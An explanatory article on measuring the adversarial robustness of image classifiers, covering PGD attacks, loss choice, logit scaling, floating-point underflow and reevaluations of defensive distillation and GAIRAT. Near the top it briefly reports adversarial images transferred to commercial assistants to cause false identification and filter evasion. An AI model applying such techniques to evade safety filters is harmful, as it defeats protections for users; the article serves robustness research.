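# Evaluating adversarial robustness: how attack settings and logit scaling change the result

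## What does a robust accuracy figure measure?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. For example, an image classifier may label an altered photograph of a cat as a dog, even though people still see a cat. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of how well a classifier withstands such changes, is the share of test images it still classifies correctly after an attack has searched for an alteration to each one that would cause an error. Researchers report it alongside clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly.

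Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on the leaderboard's largest CIFAR-10 list. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so the attacks make even this model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right.

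Commercial products also have this weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images with a standard attack on openly available vision models, then showed the altered images to assistants such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Between 22% and 100% of the attacks worked in tests of false identification and filter evasion, depending on the model and the task.

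Random testing would miss most of these failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). An attack searches for the failure directly, so the result depends on how good the search was.

### From raw scores to a loss

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one raw score for each class. These scores, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, are its logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

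$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which equals 1 in an ordinary classifier. Dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as multiplying them by a scale factor $\alpha = 1/T$. Lowering $T$ pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, and raising it evens them out. Neither changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class stays the same.

Cross-entropy loss, which most classifiers minimise in training, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class $y$:

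$$\mathrm{CE}(z, y) = -\log p_y$$

For example, a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, might assign logits of 2, 1 and 0 to a picture of a cat. Three different temperatures give the following results.

| Scale factor α | Temperature T | Scaled logits | Probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 1.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.408 |
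| 10 | 0.1 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005, about 0 | 0.00005 |

The predicted class is "cat" in every row, but the loss varies by a factor of more than 20,000. An attack that works by raising the loss therefore starts from very different loss values on the three classifiers, even though they always make the same prediction.

### What the attacker may do

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, may change and knows. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence itself, arguing that without one the claim would be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

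The attacker usually tries to cause any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model predict one particular wrong class. In some settings, only one kind of error counts. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

For the permitted change, most work on images sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far any single pixel value may move. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the change, the rule is

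$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k| \le \varepsilon$$

The common CIFAR-10 setting is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels at once. Croce and colleagues rely on limits small enough that the true class should stay the same. Real attackers are not bound by these limits and can rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend the setting as a minimum test, since a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Passing the test does not show that a model can withstand such an attacker.

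Knowledge comes in grades:

- With white-box access the attacker has the model's weights and knows the defence, and can compute gradients, meaning how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel.
- With score-only access the attacker submits inputs and receives the probabilities or logits.
- With label-only access the attacker receives nothing but the predicted class.

An attacker without the weights can also build an adversarial example on a different model and hope that it fools the target, as Zhang and colleagues did. Evaluations of defences normally assume white-box access, because a model that truly withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands less-informed ones, but not necessarily the other way round. This follows an old principle of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

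### The standard attack, and training against it

The workhorse of white-box testing is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack. Each iteration computes

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(t)}), y\big)\right)$$

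Here $f(x)$ stands for the logits, $L$ is a loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then clips any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the valid colour range.

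An evaluator using the formula chooses five settings: the loss, the step size, the number of iterations, the starting point (the original image or a random point within the limit) and the number of random restarts. For their hardest CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of 2 levels each, within the limit of 8. The fast gradient sign method, an older and much weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

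The loss deserves a second look, because it is only a stand-in for what the attacker wants. Suppose one altered version of the cat picture produces logits of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and another produces 1.4, 1.5 and 0.1. Cross-entropy is higher for the first (1.00 against 0.87), though only the second changes the answer to "dog". The margin loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner loss, tracks the decision itself:

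$$\mathrm{Margin}(z, y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

It is positive exactly when some wrong class scores higher than the true class. For the two altered pictures, it is −0.1 and +0.1.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the average loss small; adversarial training makes small the loss that remains after an attacker has done its worst to each image:

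$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\right]$$

The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images (7 steps in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues) and updates the weights on the altered images. This method lowers clean accuracy. Their network reached 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

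### Why a failed attack proves little

The quantity that everyone would like to know is the share of test images for which no permitted change whatever leads to an error. Computing it exactly is out of reach for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for very small ones. What evaluators compute is the share that survives a set $A$ of attacks:

$$\hat{R}_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model classifies } a(x_i) \text{ as } y_i\big]$$

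A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, since anyone can check the altered version, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust, because another attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and adding an attack to $A$ can lower the measurement but cannot raise it.

The formula takes the minimum separately for each image. If one attack breaks images 1, 2 and 3 out of ten and another breaks images 3, 4 and 5, each alone leaves 70% accuracy, and together they leave 50%. The effect is often smaller in practice. Croce and Hein (2020) ran the four attacks in AutoAttack on a released CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The best single attack left 44.28% accuracy, and all four together left 44.04%.

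Certification proves that no permitted change to a given image can alter the model's answer. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one model of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and a measured accuracy of 93.96%, so the true figure is known to within one percentage point. For most models, the certified figure is far too low to give such a narrow range.

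The upper bound can be loose even for an honest, well-built defence. Mądry and colleagues report that the same CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% robust accuracy under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. A weak attack can even produce a figure that is mathematically impossible. They also cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, after testing only with the one-step method. An attacker with a limit of 0.5 can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can tell the images apart.

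A weak attack always makes a defence look more robust than it is. This error can be very large, and testing more images does not reduce it. Sampling error can go in either direction, and with 10,000 test images its standard error is about half a percentage point for a figure near 50%. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) called the gap between a model's true risk and the risk that a given attack reveals "obscurity". They retested PixelDefend, which cleans up each image with a generative model before classifying it, and its accuracy fell from 75% to under 10%. The accuracy of a denoising defence for larger photographs fell from 75% to zero. The adversarially trained model in the same comparison stayed close to its original 47%.

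How much a failed attack tells us about robustness depends on whether the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close to that standard. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist every attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture has held up well for their own network: AutoAttack lowered the released model's accuracy by only one or two percentage points more than 20 steps of PGD had lowered the published model's. But the restarts used cross-entropy loss on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained themselves, and other defences change the loss surface in different ways.

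This problem, called gradient masking, occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead an attack to them. To address it, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence and tailored to how it works. Sometimes the only change an attack needs is a different loss.

In *Controlling Neural Level Sets* (2019), Atzmon, Haim and colleagues trained classifiers by locating points on the boundary between classes and pushing that boundary away from the training images. Their larger CIFAR-10 model seemed to resist PGD almost completely, with 79.74% accuracy under attack. While revising the paper, they also tried the margin loss, which lowered accuracy to 43.17%, and they published both figures. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues repeated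 the comparison with a longer search of 100 iterations and changed only the loss between runs. The model's accuracy fell from 81.30% on clean images to 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy and 40.07% under PGD with the margin loss. AutoAttack lowered it only slightly further, to 39.77%. For the other 14 CIFAR-10 models they tested at the same pixel limit, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss changed the result by less than three points, and for three of them it made the attack slightly weaker.

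Both figures for the level sets model are valid upper bounds on its robust accuracy. The first would rank this small 2019 network above the top leaderboard entry of 75.28%, while the second ranks it below the earlier model from Mądry and colleagues. The first figure is higher because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes at the scale of this model's logits, so the attack missed adversarial examples that exist.

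## Why can multiplying a model's outputs by a constant change the result of an attack?

Multiplying a classifier's logits by a positive number never changes its predictions, so its true robust accuracy stays the same, but the accuracy measured under an attack can change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, multiplied one model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and ran PGD with cross-entropy loss at each scale. The model was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack. Its measured accuracy varied considerably with the factor.

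Evaluators can use this effect in a logit scaling attack. PGD searches on logits multiplied by a chosen α, and the evaluator then tests the resulting images on the unchanged model. A bad α can therefore make the attack less effective, but it cannot make the model look weaker than it is. The gradient of the loss explains why the best α differs between models.

### The gradient at scale α

Let $p_j(\alpha)$ be the softmax probability of class $j$ at scale α. The cross-entropy loss is then

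$$L_\alpha = -\log p_y(\alpha) = -\alpha z_y + \log \sum_k e^{\alpha z_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to the image $x$ gives

$$\nabla_x L_\alpha = -\alpha \nabla_x z_y + \alpha \sum_{j} p_j(\alpha)\, \nabla_x z_j$$

The probabilities add up to one, so $\nabla_x z_y$ equals $\sum_j p_j(\alpha) \nabla_x z_y$. Substituting this leaves a sum over the wrong classes only:

$$\nabla_x L_\alpha = \alpha \sum_{j \ne y} p_j(\alpha)\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

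Each term is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the true class, and the probability of that wrong class sets its weight. Dividing the weights by their total, $1 - p_y(\alpha)$, separates the size of the gradient from its direction:

$$\nabla_x L_\alpha = \underbrace{\alpha\,(1 - p_y(\alpha))}_{\text{size}} \; \sum_{j \ne y} w_j(\alpha)\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y), \qquad w_j(\alpha) = \frac{e^{\alpha z_j}}{\sum_{k \ne y} e^{\alpha z_k}}$$

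The size factor is the same positive number for every pixel. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so in exact arithmetic this factor doesn't affect the step. The shares $w_j$ do affect it, because they change with α and a different mixture of directions can have a different sign.

### Direction: which wrong classes the attack aims at

When α is large, the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest logit) gets nearly all the weight, so the gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the margin loss. When α is close to zero, every wrong class gets the same weight, and the attack in effect lowers the true-class logit relative to the average of all the logits.

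Either extreme can weaken the attack. With equal weights, the attack uses part of the permitted change on classes that cannot overtake the true one. If it targets only the runner-up, it can fail when a lower-scoring class would be easier to reach.

Suppose a classifier has three classes and logits $z = (4, 2, 1)$, where the first class is the true one, and brightening one pixel raises the three logits at rates of 2, 1 and 4. Relative to the true class's logit, the second logit then falls at a rate of 1 and the third rises at a rate of 2. At α = 0.1 the weighted sum is 0.525 × (−1) + 0.475 × 2 = +0.425, so PGD brightens the pixel. At α = 1 it is 0.731 × (−1) + 0.269 × 2 = −0.193, so PGD darkens it.

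| α | Runner-up's share of the wrong-class weight | 1 − p_y | Step in exact arithmetic | Step in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.609 | brighten | brighten |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.156 | darken | darken |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | darken | brighten |
| 100 | about 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | darken | none |

Rounding makes the last two rows differ from what exact arithmetic would give, but it does not cause the change of direction between the first two rows.

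### Rounding: when the gradient disappears

Most neural networks run in 32-bit arithmetic or less. Software usually computes the gradient in the form that still has a separate term for the true class:

$$\alpha \Big[ (p_y - 1)\, \nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j \Big]$$

Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At α = 10 the true-class probability is 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1, so it rounds to exactly 1 and the true-class term of the gradient becomes zero. The runner-up's term stays nonzero because floating-point numbers are much closer together near zero. The remaining gradient therefore raises the runner-up's logit but no longer accounts for the true-class logit. Brightening the example pixel raises the runner-up's logit, but it raises the true-class logit twice as fast, so the step moves the image further from being misclassified.

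At α = 100 the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller becomes zero (underflow). Every term of the gradient is therefore zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the pixel doesn't change, and neither a larger step nor more iterations will help.

The gap between the two largest logits determines when this happens. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculated that the whole gradient underflows once α times the gap exceeds 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. The true-class term disappears much earlier, at a scaled gap of about 17 in 32-bit and about 37 in 64-bit. Higher precision therefore only raises the α at which the failure occurs. In the example, 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct step at α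 = 10 but loses the true-class term at α = 100. Xu and colleagues show that, for any model and any image it classifies correctly, a large enough α makes the gradient vanish.

On the level sets model of Atzmon and colleagues, PGD failed with cross-entropy but not with the margin loss. Yu and Xu found that this model's logit gaps mostly lie between about 5,000 and 25,000, far beyond the 32-bit underflow limit. Croce and Hein showed the effect by running 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits reduced both the share of zeros and the measured robustness. Given these gaps, dividing by 100 still leaves many images above the underflow limit, while dividing by 1,000 brings practically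 all of them below it.

Adjusting the step size did not solve the problem, since the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack sets its step sizes automatically and still left this model with 79.67% accuracy. When Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits at every iteration, accuracy fell to 40.06%, practically the same as with the margin loss. Cross-entropy was therefore a usable loss for this model, but the scale of the logits had made it ineffective. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, report an even larger change for another CIFAR-10 defence, whose accuracy under PGD fell from 90.2% to 12.9% when they divided the logits by a million.

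Extreme probabilities can also obstruct other kinds of attacks. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how a very low or very high softmax temperature can disrupt an attacker's search against text classifiers. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), sharpening a model's outputs cut the success of model inversion, which reconstructs private training data, from 90% to 56% without changing the predicted labels.

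### Separating direction from rounding

Large logits cause underflow, but most adversarially trained models have fairly small ones. In the TRADES model that Yu and Xu examined, the gaps between logits did not exceed 10, yet scale still affected the attack. They ran PGD several times, rescaling the logits at every iteration to hold the gap at a fixed value, and tried values from about 0.1 upwards. The attack worked best with a gap near 1 and less well with smaller or larger gaps. Once the gap was large enough to cause underflow, the attack had no effect, and measured robustness equalled clean accuracy.

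Yu and Xu attribute the entire pattern to floating-point error, with underflow above the limit and ordinary rounding below it. Their own check counts against rounding as the cause below the limit. When they repeated the test in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the curves had a similar shape apart from the point at which the attack failed completely. Rounding errors are about four trillion times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, so if they caused the weaker results below the limit, those results should have improved greatly with precision. A change in the weights of the wrong classes would produce the same curve at every precision, which is close to what Yu and Xu found.

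The later theoretical analysis by Yu and colleagues has a related weakness. It bounds the relative error by dividing a fixed rounding error, such as 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, by the size of the gradient, so the bound grows as α approaches zero and the gradient shrinks. But floating-point numbers keep roughly the same number of significant digits whatever their size, so the rounding error normally shrinks along with the gradient. The bound is a worst case that probably overstates how much rounding harms an attack at small scales.

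Direction can also explain a result from Yu and Xu, who looked at images on which ordinary cross-entropy failed and their rescaled version succeeded. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gap between the true class and the runner-up shrank to almost zero in the first few iterations and stayed there. Their method keeps the scaled gap at 1 by raising α as the real gap shrinks, so a gap of 0.01 requires α = 100. This moves the weight onto the runner-up just when that class is about to overtake the true one. With α fixed at 1, other classes keep their share of the weight and can pull the image in other directions.

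If this account is right, a larger α should strengthen attacks most on models with very small gaps. One comparison fits this prediction. Hypersphere embedding, a training method that normalises the last layer and so bounds the logits, gave a CIFAR-10 model with gaps below 1. This model's measured accuracy was 61.43% under attack with cross-entropy, 55.35% with the margin loss and 53.85% with rescaled cross-entropy. Under the same three attacks, the TRADES model's accuracy fell less, from 55.21% to 53.94% and 53.22%. Underflow cannot explain the difference between the models, because neither has gaps near the underflow limit, but two models trained in different ways are only weak evidence for this account.

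### Vision transformers have a softmax in every block

A convolutional classifier normally applies a softmax only at the end. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them in a series of attention blocks, each of which contains another softmax. Each block scores how relevant the patches are to one another, and its softmax turns those scores into weights for mixing the patches' contents. Jain and Dutta (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that underflow can occur in every one of these blocks.

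In a normally trained transformer with 12 blocks, they measured gaps between the two largest scores that reached roughly 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. With a gap of several hundred, one weight is exactly 1 and the others are exactly 0, so slightly changing the scores doesn't change the weights, and no gradient passes through the scores. Some gradient still reaches the pixels through the patch contents and the connections that bypass each block. Underflow therefore distorts the gradient but doesn't erase it, which would explain why it has much less effect here than in the level sets model.

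Jain and Dutta tested the idea by multiplying the attention scores of an adversarially trained transformer by a constant and running 100 iterations of PGD on CIFAR-10. They also developed a method that searches for a separate constant for each block.

| Factor applied to the attention scores | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85.71% | 66.78% |
| 1 (unchanged) | 87.43% | 61.10% |
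| 0.01 | 87.01% | 59.43% |
| A separate factor for each block | 87.31% | 58.01% |

Scaling the logits of a convolutional network strengthened the attack less than scaling the attention scores of the transformer. The benefit of scaling also grew as Jain and Dutta added blocks, and running ordinary PGD for 1,000 iterations did not produce the same benefit. Changing the loss does not remove the problem, because the attention softmax remains. With the margin loss, separate scaling factors still lowered accuracy from 59.98% to 57.73%.

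Unlike scaling the logits, multiplying the attention scores changes what the network computes, which is why clean accuracy also changes. In the supplement, Jain and Dutta explain that they fit the factors on training images and then give the attacker the rescaled model. The 58.01% was therefore measured on a slightly different network. A cleaner test would run the altered images through the original transformer and count the errors there.

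AutoAttack offers a check that does not depend on rescaling. A transformer with standard adversarial training kept 59.12% accuracy under 100 iterations of PGD and 53.14% under AutoAttack, a difference of six points. The difference was below four points for 16 of the 19 convolutional CIFAR-10 models that Yu and Xu tested at about the same pixel limit. Their version of PGD added momentum and shrinking steps, which may account for part of the contrast. PGD seems to overestimate the robustness of transformers more than that of typical convolutional networks, and underflow in the attention blocks is a plausible cause.

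### When to scale up and when to scale down

Shrinking the logits strengthened the attack on the level sets model, but enlarging them can strengthen an attack on a different model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied logits by 10 during a 20-step PGD attack on three CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy fell to 43.89% for GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight to training images near the decision boundary, compared with a reported 53.76% under unscaled PGD. The same change weakened the attack on the other two models. Accuracy rose from a reported 46.73% to 52.61% for standard adversarial training, and from a reported 46.79% to 68.63% for friendly adversarial training, which uses milder attacks in training. Across factors from 0.01 to 100, the attack on GAIRAT was strongest at α = 10, and the attacks on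 the other two models were strongest at α = 1.

The GAIRAT result has been explained as the recovery of a vanished gradient, with the level sets experiment cited in support. But in that experiment Croce and Hein divided the logits by their factor, so it supports scaling down. Multiplying the logits of a correctly classified image by 10 can only bring the gradient closer to underflow. PGD also uses only the sign of the gradient, so a larger gradient doesn't help, and the improvement must come from a change in the gradient's direction. Jain and Dutta make the reverse mistake by describing the attack on GAIRAT as scaling the logits down. Before reusing a published factor, a reader should check whether the logits are multiplied or divided by it.

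The right choice of α depends on the gap between the true class and the runner-up:

- **Gaps in the hundreds or thousands** call for scaling down. The cross-entropy gradient is zero or badly rounded, and the attack needs an α well below 1 to work at all.
- **Gaps well below 1** call for scaling up. Underflow is no danger, but at α = 1 the attack spreads its effort almost evenly over all the wrong classes.
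- **Gaps of a few units**, common after standard adversarial training, call for little or no scaling. Multiplying by 10 can push the scaled gap past 17, where 32-bit arithmetic loses the true-class term, and dividing by 10 moves weight to classes that are unlikely to win.

GAIRAT and MAIL, another method that reweights training images, both behave like models with small gaps. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) tested factors α of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and found that the accuracy of both methods tended to fall as α rose.

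A single α is still a compromise, because logit gaps differ between images and change during an attack. An evaluator can try several factors and count an image as broken if the attack succeeds with any of them, or use a loss that adjusts for scale automatically. Even with a good factor, PGD can still be weaker than other attacks. On the defence that *One-vs-the-Rest Loss* proposed, AutoAttack reduced accuracy further than PGD did at any of the four scales.

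## Which defences looked strong because of the scale of their outputs?

Several defences have looked strong mainly because their logits were unusually large or small. Attacks that rescaled the logits removed most or all of the apparent gain from defensive distillation in 2016, from the reweighting method GAIRAT in 2021 and from overconfident text classifiers in 2024. In 2025, a study of image classifiers repeated the central step of defensive distillation, training at a high temperature and testing at temperature 1, and reported 94% accuracy under attack.

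### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to reproduce its probabilities. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and a high softmax temperature:

1. Train a network, called the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature T, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. For an untidy 4, these might be 70% for the digit 4 and 30% for the digit 9.
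3. Train a second network on these "soft labels", again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Soft labels carry more information than a class name alone. The developers hoped these labels would reduce overfitting and make the second network less sensitive to small changes.

The first tests of defensive distillation used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and an attack that the defence's developers had designed. The attack finds pairs of pixels that push the image towards a chosen wrong class, turns them fully on or off, and stops if it has not succeeded after changing 112 pixels. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it succeeded 97% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against a distilled one. They also tested the fast gradient sign method, whose success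 rate fell from 88.03% to below 1.5% at a distillation temperature of T = 100.

Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T during training, so the network has to learn logits about T times larger to reach the same probabilities. After training, the softmax receives these larger logits undivided. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that at T = 100 the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The distilled network therefore behaves much like an ordinary classifier with its logits multiplied by 80 or more. In 32-bit arithmetic, most of its probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1 and most of its gradients round to zero.

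Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax and took the gradient of the resulting probabilities. They also simplified how the attack scores pixels, so that it could choose them one at a time. Against distilled networks, the modified attack reached the chosen wrong class on 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed slightly more pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the comparison shows no benefit from distillation.

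Rounding does not explain every failed attack on the distilled network, because the version of the developers' attack that works directly on the logits, where gradients do not vanish, also fails. Carlini and Wagner point out that this version treats a change in any logit as equally important, even when the class has practically no chance of being predicted. They argue that larger logits magnify this flaw, but scaling the logits does not change which pixels the attack picks. For each pair of pixels, the attack multiplies the rate at which the target logit rises by the rate at which the other logits together fall, and it picks the pair with the largest product. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies every product by 10,000, which leaves their order unchanged. The logit version must fail for another reason, perhaps because training on soft labels changes how the logits of unlikely classes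 move relative to the rest.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. For a target class $t$, they minimised a margin loss computed from the logits, together with a penalty on the size of the change:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Carlini and Wagner made one attack for each of three measures of change to an image: the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance and the largest change to any pixel. The constant κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the next highest. All three attacks succeeded on every image tested, on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

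These attacks have no fixed limit on how much they can change an image, so the useful comparison is how much change they needed. On MNIST, the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, measured as Euclidean distance, was 1.76 for the ordinary network and 2.2 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which understates the 80% increase on CIFAR-10. Even so, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by less than three levels out of 255.

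In their most direct test, they trained MNIST networks that differed only in temperature, from T = 1 to T = 100, and attacked each one. The developers' attack became much less successful as T rose, as it had in the original work, where its success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. For the new Euclidean attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance from an original image to its adversarial example was −0.05, so raising the temperature had not made the networks harder to fool.

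An attacker also did not need the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tested them on a distilled one. With κ = 40, nearly all of them fooled the distilled network. Between two ordinary networks, κ = 20 was enough, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

Dividing the logits by T does not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner write that they do not know why. The method is a weak attack because it takes a single large step, so its failure is poor evidence of robustness.

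The defence's developers, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that both transferred examples and the new attacks could evade it, and they attributed the second weakness to gradient masking. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. It runs the first network 20 times on each training image with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the logits vary. The second network has an additional "outlier" class, which receives more of an image's label the more the logits vary, up to 90%.

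On MNIST, the revised network reached 97.28% clean accuracy, compared with 98.41% without the defence. It restored or flagged many slightly altered digits, but the protection weakened as the changes grew, and one of the optimisation attacks still succeeded over a range of settings. Transferred examples did about as well as direct attacks, and Papernot and McDaniel took this as a sign that the new version masks gradients less. They describe the evaluation as preliminary.

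### GAIRAT

Very small logits can mislead an evaluator as well. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued that networks lack the capacity to fit every altered image in adversarial training, and should concentrate on the images closest to the decision boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, runs ten steps of PGD on each training image and counts the number of steps $s$ at which the network still classifies it correctly. In the main experiments, the image's weight in the training loss is

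$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(5\,(1 - 2s/10)\big)}{2}$$

The weight is almost 1 for an image the network gets wrong from the start, 0.5 for one that lasts five steps and 0.000045 for one that lasts all ten. The hardest images therefore count about 22,000 times as much as the easiest.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that, at the end of training, GAIRAT kept 53.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training. With 40 steps from each of five random starting points, the figures were 50.32% and 46.08%. They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps and concluded that it had converged.

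In an appendix to the same paper, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported that the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard adversarial training dropped to around 40% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, so GAIRAT lost its advantage. They attributed this to a mismatch between the attack used in training and the one used in testing, and left the problem for future work.

Hitaj and colleagues exposed the weakness with the logit scaling attack. At α = 10, 20 steps of PGD reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 43.89%, but the same factor made the attack weaker against standard and friendly adversarial training. A more thorough search did not make up for a poorly chosen scale. Against the friendly adversarial training model at α = 10, the attack with five restarts left 69.30% accuracy, slightly more than the 68.63% left by the shorter attack.

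The size of each change is uncertain because the unscaled and scaled results come from different networks. Hitaj and colleagues took the unscaled results from the GAIRAT paper, but ran the scaled attack on a GAIRAT network they had retrained and on a publicly released model for standard adversarial training. Their own tests with different values of α do confirm that scaling up the logits strengthens the attack against GAIRAT and weakens it against the other two defences.

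Hitaj and colleagues attributed the drop to the return of a vanished gradient, but the level sets experiment they cited, by Croce and Hein, divided the logits. A change in the gradient's direction fits the evidence much better. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, a paper from NTT, reports results for GAIRAT and several other methods trained under similar conditions. The table shows some of these results for a small CIFAR-10 network. The gap is the true-class logit minus the highest wrong-class logit, averaged over altered training images.

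| Training method | Average logit gap | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 0.26 | 62.0% | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| MAIL | 0.03 | 55.0% | 42.1% | 39.6% |
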